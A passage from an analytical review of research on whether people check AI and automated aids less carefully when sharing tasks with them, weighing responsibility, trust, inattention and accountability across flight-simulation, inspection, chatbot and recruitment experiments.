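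A more recent study of AI assistance, *Whose mind is it anyway?* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025), measured brain rhythms instead. It analysed EEG data from 27 people who played a risk-taking card game with and without what they took to be an AI assistant. The strength of their alpha and beta rhythms changed when they believed they had AI help. Villa and colleagues propose using these rhythms to track the sense of agency from moment to moment, without interrupting people to ask for ratings.

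A change in these rhythms doesn't show that people monitored outcomes less. The feedback-related negativity is a response to a particular piece of feedback, whereas alpha and beta rhythms are ongoing activity that also varies with attention and movement. The change may not even reflect a weaker sense of agency. Beta activity was higher with the supposed AI, and one earlier study that Villa and colleagues cite linked higher beta activity to a stronger sense of agency.

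### Does a weaker signal mean more mistakes?

In the scanner experiment, participants showed no sign of timing their actions worse with a co-player, as they might have if they were monitoring carelessly. When they stopped the balloon themselves, they lost about as many points with a co-player as without one. They lost fewer points overall with a co-player, about 26 per trial against 40 when alone, but much of that difference came from the co-player stopping about 7 of the 30 balloons on shared trials.

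The robot experiment is harder to interpret. Balloons burst less often with Cozmo (13.1% of trials) than without it (19.5%), but Cozmo saved many that might otherwise have burst. The fairest comparison would use only the 40% of trials with Cozmo on which it was not going to act, but Ciardo and colleagues report only the totals. If all the bursts with Cozmo happened on those trials, about a third of them ended in a burst, far more than when participants played alone. The figure would be lower if some balloons burst while Cozmo was still reaching for its cube.

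Even a third would not necessarily mean that people had stopped paying attention, because they could watch the balloon closely and still decide to leave it to Cozmo. Waiting was a reasonable risk, since participants lost nothing if the robot rescued the balloon.

Learning would be a better test, since the main reason to monitor results is to do better next time. The balloon game left little to learn because the speed changed unpredictably. *Examining Social Cognition with Embodied Robots* reports an experiment that did measure learning. Some participants played with the robot Cozmo for 20 minutes, while others played a game without it. They all then gambled, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for Cozmo, and had to learn which colours were more likely to win. Those who had played with Cozmo learned the odds more slowly, even though they showed a larger reward positivity, a brain response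 to good results that occurs at about the same time as the feedback-related negativity.

That experiment varied familiarity with a robot, not responsibility, so it doesn't show what happens when people feel less responsible. It does show that people can have a larger response to feedback without learning faster, so it's risky to infer poor learning from a smaller response.

El Zein and colleagues told participants in their gambling task that some gambles were better than others and that they should try to pick the better ones. In fact, every gamble won half the time, so there was nothing to learn. If the gambles had really differed, the researchers could have tested the link directly by checking whether people learned more slowly when they shared the decision, and whether those whose brain responses weakened most were also the slowest to learn.

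## Do people check less when a machine shares the task, and is responsibility the reason?

People often check less, or check less well, when a machine has already done part of the job. The evidence that they do so because they feel less responsible is much weaker. In an older flight simulation, people who said they had shifted responsibility to an automated aid made more errors, but so did people who thought the aid made them more accurate. In a more recent experiment, people who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already inspected missed more defects than people who worked alone, but they did not report feeling less responsible.

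### An aid that missed six events

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The other half had to notice the events themselves.

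The aid was not an AI system, and its mistakes were scripted. Of the 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six. Missing a problem that the machine did not flag is called an omission error. Aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions although the map or gauges would have shown them the mistake. Both kinds of error are forms of automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

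Yet the aided group did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68 for the unaided group. They got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. Someone who followed the aid blindly and never missed an announcement would have got 88 events right, more than the average unaided student. Relying on the aid was therefore sensible if every event mattered equally, but it would be a bad policy in a real cockpit if the events the aid failed to announce were the dangerous ones.

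After the flights, Skitka asked the students who had flown with the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map points. Among 39 students, those who agreed more strongly made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, which is high for a questionnaire.

But the belief that the aid made responses more accurate correlated with errors almost as strongly, at 0.44 and 0.59. With only 39 students, the difference between 0.66 for responsibility and 0.59 for trust is too small to favour either explanation. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors (−0.35 and −0.44), as one would expect if distrust made them check. Skitka's written summary reverses this last result, but the figures in the table support this reading.

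The wording of the question is a bigger problem. A student who said she off-loaded responsibility for the gauges may have felt she wasn't accountable for missing one, or she may just have let the aid watch them. In the second case, her answer describes her failure to check and can't explain it. She also answered after making her errors, so they may have influenced her answer.

### Searching as long but finding less

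In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked both people who worked with a machine and people who worked alone about responsibility. The researchers were looking for social loafing, or putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. They analysed data from 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults.

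The images were blurred, and students had to move a small square over them with the mouse to sharpen one part at a time. This let the computer record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly marked the defects in red. These students watched Panda photograph some boards before they started, but the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. The marks showed every defect in the first three blocks of 80 images but missed five of the 24 defects in the last block.

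On average, students who worked after Panda found 3.30 of those five defects, while students who worked alone found 4.23. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much of each board they uncovered (around 90%) or in how long they searched. They also gave similar answers when asked how much effort they had put in, how well they had done and whether they "felt responsible for the task".

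Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. They cite similar findings with other machines. In one study, people working with an automated assistant opened the information they needed to spot an error but still missed the error. In another, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

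*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle chatbot errors, distinguishes trying to check from succeeding. If this distinction is right, common measures of verification effort can be misleading. A recruiter may open every applicant's file and spend a minute on each, yet take in very little because she already has the software's ranking in mind. A count of the files she opened would not show how little she took in.

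However, the circuit-board result is not very secure. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, but their test statistic implies a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. Their statistical comparisons of search time and area covered only the first three blocks, but the missed defects all came in the fourth. They also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one about working with robots and one about visual inspection, so different kinds of students may have signed up.

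The groups also had different experience by the time the robot failed. Students working alone had spent three blocks finding defects themselves, while students in the robot group had not seen an unmarked defect in 240 images. People tend to miss rare things they are searching for, even without a partner, so the rarity of unmarked defects might by itself account for some of the missed defects.

The experiment provides no evidence that the robot group was less attentive because they felt less responsible. If they had felt less responsible, their responsibility ratings would probably have been lower, but there was no detectable difference between the groups. This does not rule the explanation out, because the rating was a single item and a sample of 42 could easily miss a modest difference. Students may also have felt responsible for the search as a whole, which is what the question asked about,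 but not for a defect that Panda should have caught.

An earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe found the opposite combination. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. They performed equally well in all conditions, but those working with a robot tended to report less effort.

### When the partner is another person

If sharing a task makes people careless by making them feel less responsible, human partners should have this effect too. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this in two experiments modelled on hospitals where two radiologists read the same breast scan. Participants searched noisy images for a hidden letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

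In the first experiment, with 60 people, inspectors could not see their partner's marks. Team members searched for as long as people working alone, covered as much of each image and found at least as many targets. When Cymek combined the results of a first and a second inspector, the pair had found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors could see marks that they thought the first inspector had made. The marks were scripted, and were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images. Second inspectors spent 7.02 seconds on each image, first inspectors spent 8.89 seconds, and people working alone spent 7.62 seconds. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not significant, so these times are not clear evidence of loafing. Most of the gap between first and second inspectors came from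 first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew someone would see their marks.

In the last quarter, the marks stopped, although there were still nine targets to find. Second inspectors found 3.05 of them on average, and people working alone found 3.21. Unlike the students with the robot, the second inspectors did barely worse than people working alone, even though they too had seen no unmarked targets until then. This is slight evidence that lack of practice doesn't explain the robot result. But the second inspectors may have become more alert because the marks disappeared completely, whereas the robot kept marking 19 of the 24 defects.

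Cymek asked participants about effort but not responsibility, so these experiments can't test the claim directly. They are more useful alongside the earlier studies that Cymek reviews. In one pair of experiments, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who could see a highly reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less and missed more faulty batches, but those who couldn't see their partner's ratings did not. In another study, people spent less time reviewing a document and missed more errors when a reliable person had reviewed it first, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

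Everyone in these teams shared the job, but people did less only when they could see that their partner had done the work well. If sharing alone made people feel less responsible and therefore careless, those who could not see their partner's results should have loafed too. The finding fits trust better than diffusion of responsibility, although seeing a partner's good work might also make someone feel that less depends on her.

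Some evidence does point towards diffusion of responsibility. Cymek describes studies in which people supervised an automated chemical plant, either alone or with a partner doing the same task. Those with a partner cross-checked the automation less, and in one study the two people together checked no more of its decisions than one person alone. In interview studies about double-checking medicine doses, the risks that came up included lower individual responsibility, along with time pressure and deference to authority.

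### A rule for deciding when to check

A simple rule shows why it's so hard to identify the cause from the behaviour. This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers. Suppose someone checks an AI's output when

s × p × d × L > c

where:

- s is the share of the loss from an error that she feels is her own
- p is the chance, as she sees it, that the AI is wrong
- d is the chance that checking would find the error
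- L is the size of the loss
- c is the cost of checking, such as time and effort

The left side is the value of checking to her. She checks if it's greater than the effort of checking. The table starts with someone who feels fully responsible and thinks the AI is wrong one time in twenty, then changes one or two things at a time. The effort of checking stays at 3 throughout.

| Situation | s | p | d | L | Value of checking | Does she check? |
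|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 4 | Yes |
| She feels less responsible | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 2.4 | No |
| She trusts the AI more | 1 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 100 | 2.4 | No |
| She expects to spot fewer errors | 1 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 100 | 2.4 | No |
| She feels slightly less responsible | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 3.2 | Yes |
| She feels less responsible, but more is at stake | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 200 | 4.8 | Yes |

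She stops checking in three of these situations: when she feels that the decision is no longer hers, when she trusts the AI more, and when she doubts that checking would help. She would also stop if checking took more effort, for example if the files took longer to open and c rose from 3 to 5. Someone who watched only her behaviour couldn't tell which of these had made her stop.

Under this rule, lower responsibility could also matter in some experiments and not in others. If responsibility falls from 1 to 0.8, the person still checks, because checking is still worthwhile. If it falls to 0.6, the person stops checking when the loss is 100 but not when it is 200. If people think roughly this way, feeling less responsible should affect their checking mostly when they were already close to not checking. An experiment with very easy checks or very high stakes could therefore miss the effect.

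Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) develop a fuller mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result. As in the simple rule, checking is worth more when the AI errs more often, when the worker is better at spotting errors and when she loses more from a failure. But if she finds an error, she has to redo the task, which takes effort and may also go wrong, so checking is worth less to her if she is slow or unreliable at doing the task herself.

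In the model, the worker and her employer have separate losses from failure. She might lose little from a mistake that does her employer great harm, so skipping the check can be good for her but bad for her employer. Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the worker has no psychological bias. They also show that a small difference in her ability to detect errors can switch her from checking carefully to not checking at all. These results come from a model, so they don't establish how often real workers behave this way.

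The recruiter may fully accept that she is answerable for the shortlist and still open few files, because a poor hire loses the company money but has very little effect on her. In the simple rule, s combines how answerable a person feels for a loss with how much they care about it. A questionnaire about responsibility may measure only the first.

### Trust and inattention

Trust is the most obvious alternative to responsibility as an explanation, because people who think a machine is rarely wrong have less reason to check it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. People are generally more complacent when a system is more reliable. In one study, people detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the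 task by hand.

But trust can't fully explain the lack of checking. On average, the aided students in Skitka's flight experiment thought the aid announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the real figure was 94% for both. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though they underrated it.

Inattention may explain this better. The students had to steer continuously while watching the map and four gauges. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to tasks that people must do by hand. In one experiment they review, consistently reliable automation made people with several tasks more complacent, but not people with only one. Eye-tracking studies also found that people who missed a machine's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing. Putting that information in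 the middle of the screen did not solve the problem, so people were not missing errors just because they had to look elsewhere.

Merritt and colleagues point out that workload can draw people's attention away even when they don't trust the machine much. They also asked 475 online participants how often they would monitor automated systems in imagined situations. People who thought monitoring was important said they would do more of it, and this held after accounting for their general trust in machines. Because the answers were about hypothetical behaviour, they are only modest evidence that attitudes to monitoring matter separately from trust.

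In the chemical-checking experiments, second checkers who relied on a good partner did not put more effort into their other task, for which they alone were responsible. If they had neglected the checks only because they were too busy, one would expect them to put the saved effort into that task. They may have wanted to do less work, or the other task may not have had room for more effort.

The checking rule also doesn't describe inattention well. Someone who skips a check because it isn't worth the effort has made at least a rough choice. A pilot who looks at a display without taking it in has already put in most of the effort of checking and gets little for it. In the rule's terms, d has fallen without her noticing. Feeling responsible might help her concentrate, so low responsibility could be one cause of inattention. But the research that Merritt and colleagues review connects attention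 with workload and reliability, and the one comparison of responsibility ratings, in the circuit-board experiment, found no difference.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

Chatbots let researchers study checking in a more ordinary setting, because users can look up an answer whenever they like. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites two experiments that compared people with and without AI help. In one, people who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts less and did worse. In the other, people who used ChatGPT to choose between options visited fewer outside websites than people who used Google, but chose just as well. Some of the difference in website visits is inevitable, since a search engine mostly offers links and a chatbot gives an answer.

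In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The researchers made three of the six answers wrong, in random order, and gave some participants a warm chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is a better way to measure checking than asking people afterwards whether they checked.

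Most people were consistent across the six questions. Eighty-two visited sources other than AI tools on every question, and 63 on none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit these sources. People did not check significantly more when the answer was wrong. The warm manner did not significantly affect checking either, but it made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

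The link with trust fits the checking rule, but it's only a correlation. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task, when people who had looked things up were more likely to know that half the answers were wrong. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, as well as low trust leading people to check. Participants were also more likely to check questions they thought were too hard for the chatbot, but they gave that rating after answering too.

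Yazan and colleagues did not measure how responsible people felt. Those who always checked may have felt responsible for getting their answers right, or they may have distrusted chatbots, enjoyed quizzes or been conscientious in general. They stood to gain only about 10 pence a question, so money can't explain much of their checking. In the rule's terms, L must have included something else, such as wanting to be right.

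The figures probably also overstate how often people check in daily life. Many people abandoned the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. The question pages had a web search button. Yazan and colleagues also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, and these people were presumably among the least likely to check.

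Other research suggests lower rates of checking. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of any platform in the study. Hovering gives a quick preview and clicking opens the source, so people used the easier check more often, as one would expect if effort matters.

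When people explain why they check, they mention stakes and plausibility. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 38% of participants said they always verified a chatbot's information and 51% said they did so selectively. One participant said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it unaided. The first reason corresponds to L in the rule and the second to p. The third probably raises p as well, since someone who knows little about a subject can't rule out a mistake. But people may not know why they check, and the 38% figure is hard to reconcile with how rarely people click on references.

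A tool's design can also reduce checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing users how uncertain a chatbot was. One kind of display led people to check outside sources less than they did without it. The researchers suggest that people could judge the answer's reliability from the display itself, which would make a separate check less valuable. One participant said they had not verified an answer because the tool had already summarised "all key information". A user could think that and still feel fully responsible for the final answer.

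## Does making people answerable make them check more?

Sometimes it does. In two experiments, students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their work. Being answerable had no significant effect on professional pilots, or on students who shortlisted job applicants with an AI dashboard. These experiments are the most direct causal evidence about carelessness, because the experimenters decided who was answerable.

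However, these studies raise responsibility, while the claim is that AI lowers it, and the two changes may not have equal and opposite effects. Someone who already feels fully responsible can't feel much more responsible, but might check less if the feeling faded. Making people accountable also gives them an audience, which can change what they do whether or not they feel more responsible.

### Students and pilots

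In the mid-1990s, the researchers behind the NASA work on automation bias ran parallel studies of accountability in students and professional pilots. According to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), research had found that accountability could reduce many biases in judgement, but it was unclear how far this extended to performing tasks.

Making students answerable seems to have made them check more. In a flight simulation study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, some students had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues report that these students verified the automated aid's recommendations more and showed less automation bias. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, adds that they made fewer omission and commission errors.

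This is better evidence than the correlation in Skitka's earlier flight experiment, because the experimenters imposed the demand before the students made their decisions.

But the result doesn't show that feeling more responsible caused the extra checking. A student who expects to explain her mistakes to a researcher may check to avoid embarrassment or to obey someone in charge. Wilkins notes that in earlier accountability research, the experimenter posed as an authority figure and stayed nearby.

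The pilots flew simulated flights in a computerised cockpit. Requiring them to account for themselves had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other information. They were also less likely to make errors.

The randomised comparison doesn't support the claim that feeling accountable makes pilots check. The second comparison, of the same pilots on the same flights, would support that claim if read alone. There are several ways both results could be correct.

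The experimenters may have failed to change how accountable the pilots felt. Professional pilots answer for their flying throughout their careers, so a researcher's demand may have added little. In that case, feeling accountable could still matter, but the experiment didn't test it. Another possibility is that the feeling didn't cause the checking. Carefulness may have produced both, or checking may have led the pilots to feel accountable.

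The pilots' accounts of their own conduct may be unreliable. When they described how they had made their decisions, they tended to remember warning signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. The researchers also made the comparison after the main test had failed, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) presents accountability as a way to reduce bias, but it describes results for people who "perceived themselves as accountable". They may not be the same people the experimenters made accountable.

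A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), again found an effect on students. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates identified targets with help from an automated aid that was 60% reliable for some students and 80% reliable for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

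The most likely explanation is that accountable students caught more of the bad aid's mistakes, which would fit the checking rule because checking is more useful when the machine is often wrong. But the difference could also have disappeared because accountable students did worse with the good aid. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only 13 people, so chance could also explain much of the result. Few employers would keep software that was wrong 40% of the time, so the result may not apply to tools used at work.

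### A duty to check and a reason to doubt

Kupfer and colleagues' experiment is closer to the recruiter's situation. Participants imagined they worked in human resources and had to fill two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants and rank them.

The dashboard's front page showed the software's supposed rating of each applicant's suitability. Other pages described each person's background, gave more detail on their education, abilities and personality, and contained transcripts of interviews with a chatbot. The researchers planted three errors for each post. The software overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the other pages, so the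 time they spent and the other pages they opened are reasonable measures of checking.

One group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read about its members' legal responsibility. A third read that AI had processed the applications, that similar systems had made errors, and that verifying the ratings was therefore essential.

| Average per person | Description only | Told they were responsible | Warned about errors |
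|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Detailed pages opened, second post | 8.4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second post | 15 | 18 | 32 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first post | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second post | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| Rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.16 | 4.26 |

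The warned group opened significantly more detailed pages for the first post than the description-only group, and spent significantly longer on the transcripts for the second. It also rated its own decisions significantly higher, although they were no better. The group that read about its responsibility did not differ significantly from the description-only group on any measure of checking or decision quality.

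Both sets of instructions told people to verify the ratings and differed mainly in the reason they gave. One group learned that the law required them to check, and the other learned that the software might be wrong. In terms of the checking rule, the warning about the software raised the perceived chance of an error, while the legal text was meant to raise the person's own share in the loss.

These results don't clearly show that doubt makes people check and responsibility doesn't. That conclusion requires comparing the two instructed groups with each other, and the difference between them could be due to chance. For detailed pages opened in the first task (15.2 against 10.5), the published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.08.

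Kupfer and colleagues review other research that also supports giving people reasons to doubt the system. People controlling a simulated industrial process relied less on the supporting system if they had already seen it fail in training. In a flight simulation, people who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. Adding a second crew member did not reduce the bias.

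### How much the shortlist experiment can rule out

The experiment does allow a rough estimate of how much checking each extra point of felt responsibility produces. The responsibility text raised the rating by 0.86 points out of 5 and the number of detailed pages opened for the first post by 2.15. If the text affected checking only by making people feel more responsible, then:

pages per point = 2.15 ÷ 0.86 = 2.5

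This avoids comparing conscientious people with less conscientious ones, because people were randomly assigned to read the text. But the estimate is very imprecise. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval for pages by 0.86 gives a range from 4.5 fewer pages per point to 9.5 more. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 0.86 is itself uncertain (0.05 to 1.57). The assumption is also doubtful, since the text ordered people to check as well. And people rated whether they had checked because they felt responsible, so the rating doesn't measure the feeling alone.

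The researchers had planned for about 90 participants to detect medium-sized effects, but the relevant comparison had only 60, with 28 in one group and 32 in the other. A sample of that size can reliably detect a difference of at least about seven detailed pages, enough to nearly double the description-only group's checking. The study could therefore have missed a smaller increase that an employer might find worthwhile.

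Kupfer and colleagues also excluded four people who had worked unusually fast on both posts. A reminder of responsibility might slow down someone who rushes through ten applications, so excluding such people could have hidden part of an effect. With only four of them, it can't have hidden much.

### People who already expect to be judged

Kupfer and colleagues suggest another reason why the text about responsibility changed so little. Participants in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, partly because researchers ask them to take the task seriously. Skitka and her colleagues had the same problem when they tried to manipulate responsibility. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, participants worked in a university computer room, up to six at a time, and even those who read nothing about responsibility may have felt that someone would look at their choices.

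If so, the experiment compared people who felt answerable with people who felt slightly more answerable. The effect could be larger for a recruiter who works alone and expects nobody to look at how she reached her shortlist. It could also be smaller, because real recruiters already have a manager, and a notice about data protection law would be one of many they receive.

Wilkins partly avoided this problem by using a different comparison. He asked 40 people to play a computer simulation with an automated partner, with no authority figure present. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. Telling people that nobody is recording them comes closer than most experiments to lowering accountability. But it also suggests that the game doesn't matter, so people may have put in less effort for that reason.

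The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the automated partner, in their own scores and in the partner's score. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) later published the study in a journal as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. Sharing resources is different from checking, so this is only indirect evidence about how much effort people put into checking, but it suggests that expecting an interview can change how people work with a machine.

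The evidence is fairly weak even for that. Wilkins compared the groups on eleven measures. If the measures were independent and accountability had no effect, there would be about a 43% chance of at least one significant difference. Wilkins found three, which is less likely to happen by chance, but the three are probably connected because giving away resources affects both scores.

Wilkins also asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. He expected higher ratings from those awaiting an interview, but the groups did not differ significantly. So participants' behaviour changed without a detectable change in how accountable they said they were. Kupfer and colleagues found the opposite, with higher responsibility ratings but no detectable change in checking.

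If accountability affected behaviour mainly by making people feel responsible, the feeling and the behaviour should usually change together. These studies are small and their questionnaires are weak, so the mismatch could easily come from poor measurement. Someone who knows an interview is coming might even feel less prepared for it than someone who only has to imagine one. Still, neither experiment shows a change in the feeling followed by a change in checking, which is the evidence needed to support the claim.

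Researchers also don't know how long the effect of accountability lasts. Wilkins points out that most of the experiments were short. A recruiter who reads that she is responsible for her shortlists may take care over the first and forget the message by the fiftieth.

### Answering for the method or the result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer for how it turned out. An employer could ask the recruiter which files she opened and why she rejected the eighth applicant, or wait a year and judge her by how well the new employees perform.

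Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. The same seems plausible for checking. People who must explain their method know what to do differently, but those judged by results may worry more without knowing how to improve, especially if the results depend partly on luck.

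They offer this as one possible reason their instructions failed, but it doesn't fit the instructions very well. Participants read that they were responsible for the selection decision, which sounds like accountability for an outcome. But the text also said they would answer questions about their reasoning, which is accountability for the process. If process accountability reliably made people check, we might expect the instructions to have had at least some effect.

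Accountability for accuracy sometimes works better than accountability for process. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their process, for their accuracy, for both or for neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest, and accountability for accuracy improved forecasts more than accountability for process. The gap grew over time. But process accountability led people to share what they knew more effectively, which made observers more accurate. People accountable for both forecast more accurately than those accountable only for process, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

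Feedback may help explain why these findings differ from those in the research that Kupfer and colleagues cite. Over ten months, a forecaster can see which predictions failed and change her approach. Someone who spends ten minutes choosing applicants for an imaginary job never finds out how they would have performed. A real recruiter eventually sees how the people she hired turn out, but she learns almost nothing about the people she rejected, so she could keep rejecting the same kind of good applicant for years.

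Process accountability also depends on what the audience can see. If an employer logged which files the recruiter opens, she would probably open more of them. But the circuit-board experiment suggests that people can look at something without taking it in. A requirement to record checks could therefore make people check more without finding more errors.

### When following the machine is easier to defend

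Accountability can also make people more willing to follow a machine. In a 1999 review that Wilkins summarises, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people learn before they decide that they will be held accountable, and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know what their audience wants can give them that. If the recruiter's manager paid for the ranking software and admires it, inviting its top five applicants may be the easiest choice to justify.

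In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tested how accountability affects reliance on algorithms in an accounting experiment. Participants imagined that they owned a house and estimated its value from photographs, its features and the prices of similar houses. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a small business loan application. The researchers treat the loan application as the more accountable situation because an outsider would review the figure.

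Participants then received a valuation, either from a website's algorithm or from a human estate agent, and gave a final estimate. Some also saw a high but imperfect accuracy rate for the adviser. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. The usual formula for this is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first values the house at $300,000 and the algorithm suggests $340,000. If she settles on $320,000, the weight is 20,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

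When participants saw no accuracy rate, those reporting a value for a loan relied more on the algorithm than those deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not specifically predicted this, but they suggest that people who expect scrutiny want to appear objective and see algorithms as less biased than humans. In a follow-up experiment, they told some participants reporting a value for the loan to aim for objectivity and others to aim for accuracy. Those told to aim for objectivity preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly.

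Showing the accuracy rate increased reliance on the human agent in both situations, and on the algorithm when people were deciding whether to sell. It had less effect on reliance on the algorithm when people were reporting to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny examine advice more critically, so they notice that a high accuracy rate still leaves room for errors. They also think these people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's.

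On this account, people who must justify themselves pay attention to whatever their audience might criticise. Following the algorithm looks defensible until they can see its errors, and then it looks riskier. This might help explain why, in the dashboard experiment, a warning about errors seemed to increase checking more than a statement of responsibility did, although the two experiments measured different things.

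The house experiment is limited evidence about accountability. Selling a house and applying for a loan differ in other ways, and an applicant might want a high valuation. That alone wouldn't explain why the accuracy rate helped the human adviser more than the algorithm, since participants had the same motive with either. Weight of advice also doesn't measure checking. A person who compares the algorithm's figure with recent sales and finds it convincing gets the same score as one who copies it without thought.

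Higher stakes don't consistently make people rely on AI more appropriately either. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes experiments that raised the stakes of an ordinarily low-stakes task. Pressure could make people better or worse at relying on AI advice appropriately, depending on the conditions and the kind of explanation that came with the advice. So people with more to lose don't always check more usefully, even if they have more reason to check.

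### Tests with current AI

There is little randomised evidence yet on how accountability affects people who use current AI systems. Liu and Wu's experiment with physicians and GPT-5.2 comes closest. Its prompts about responsibility appeared when a physician and the AI disagreed, so a general reminder at the start of the day might not have the same effect.

People tend to adopt algorithmic advice selectively, when it matches what they already believe. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat ask whether accountability would reduce this tendency in public organisations. More checking might not be enough to reduce it, because people could spend the extra effort looking for faults in advice they dislike.

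An experiment under way should help separate the effects of accountability from those of trust. According to the registry entry for *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, participants will forecast demand for a product from two numerical features, with or without an AI tool. The researchers will independently vary how much participants trust the tool and how accountable they are for its errors. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027.

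Varying the two separately would show whether accountability changes reliance among people with the same reasons to trust the AI, which neither the dashboard experiment nor the flight simulations could show. But participants will have only two numbers to consider and little to look up, so the trial may be a better measure of whether people follow an AI than of how hard they check it. Accountability also doesn't guarantee checking, since lawyers answer for everything they file and some have still cited cases that an AI invented.

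## Do people cheat more or give less when a machine acts for them?

People often cheat more when a machine acts for them, and in one set of experiments they cheated far more. How much more depends heavily on how they instruct the machine. Nobody has yet shown that they cheat more because they feel less responsible. Trust and saved effort, the main rival explanations for poor checking, matter less here because most participants had a fair idea of what they were asking for. But they may have cheated because the instructions were vague, because they could deny what they meant, or because they thought the researchers allowed it.

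### Reporting dice through a machine

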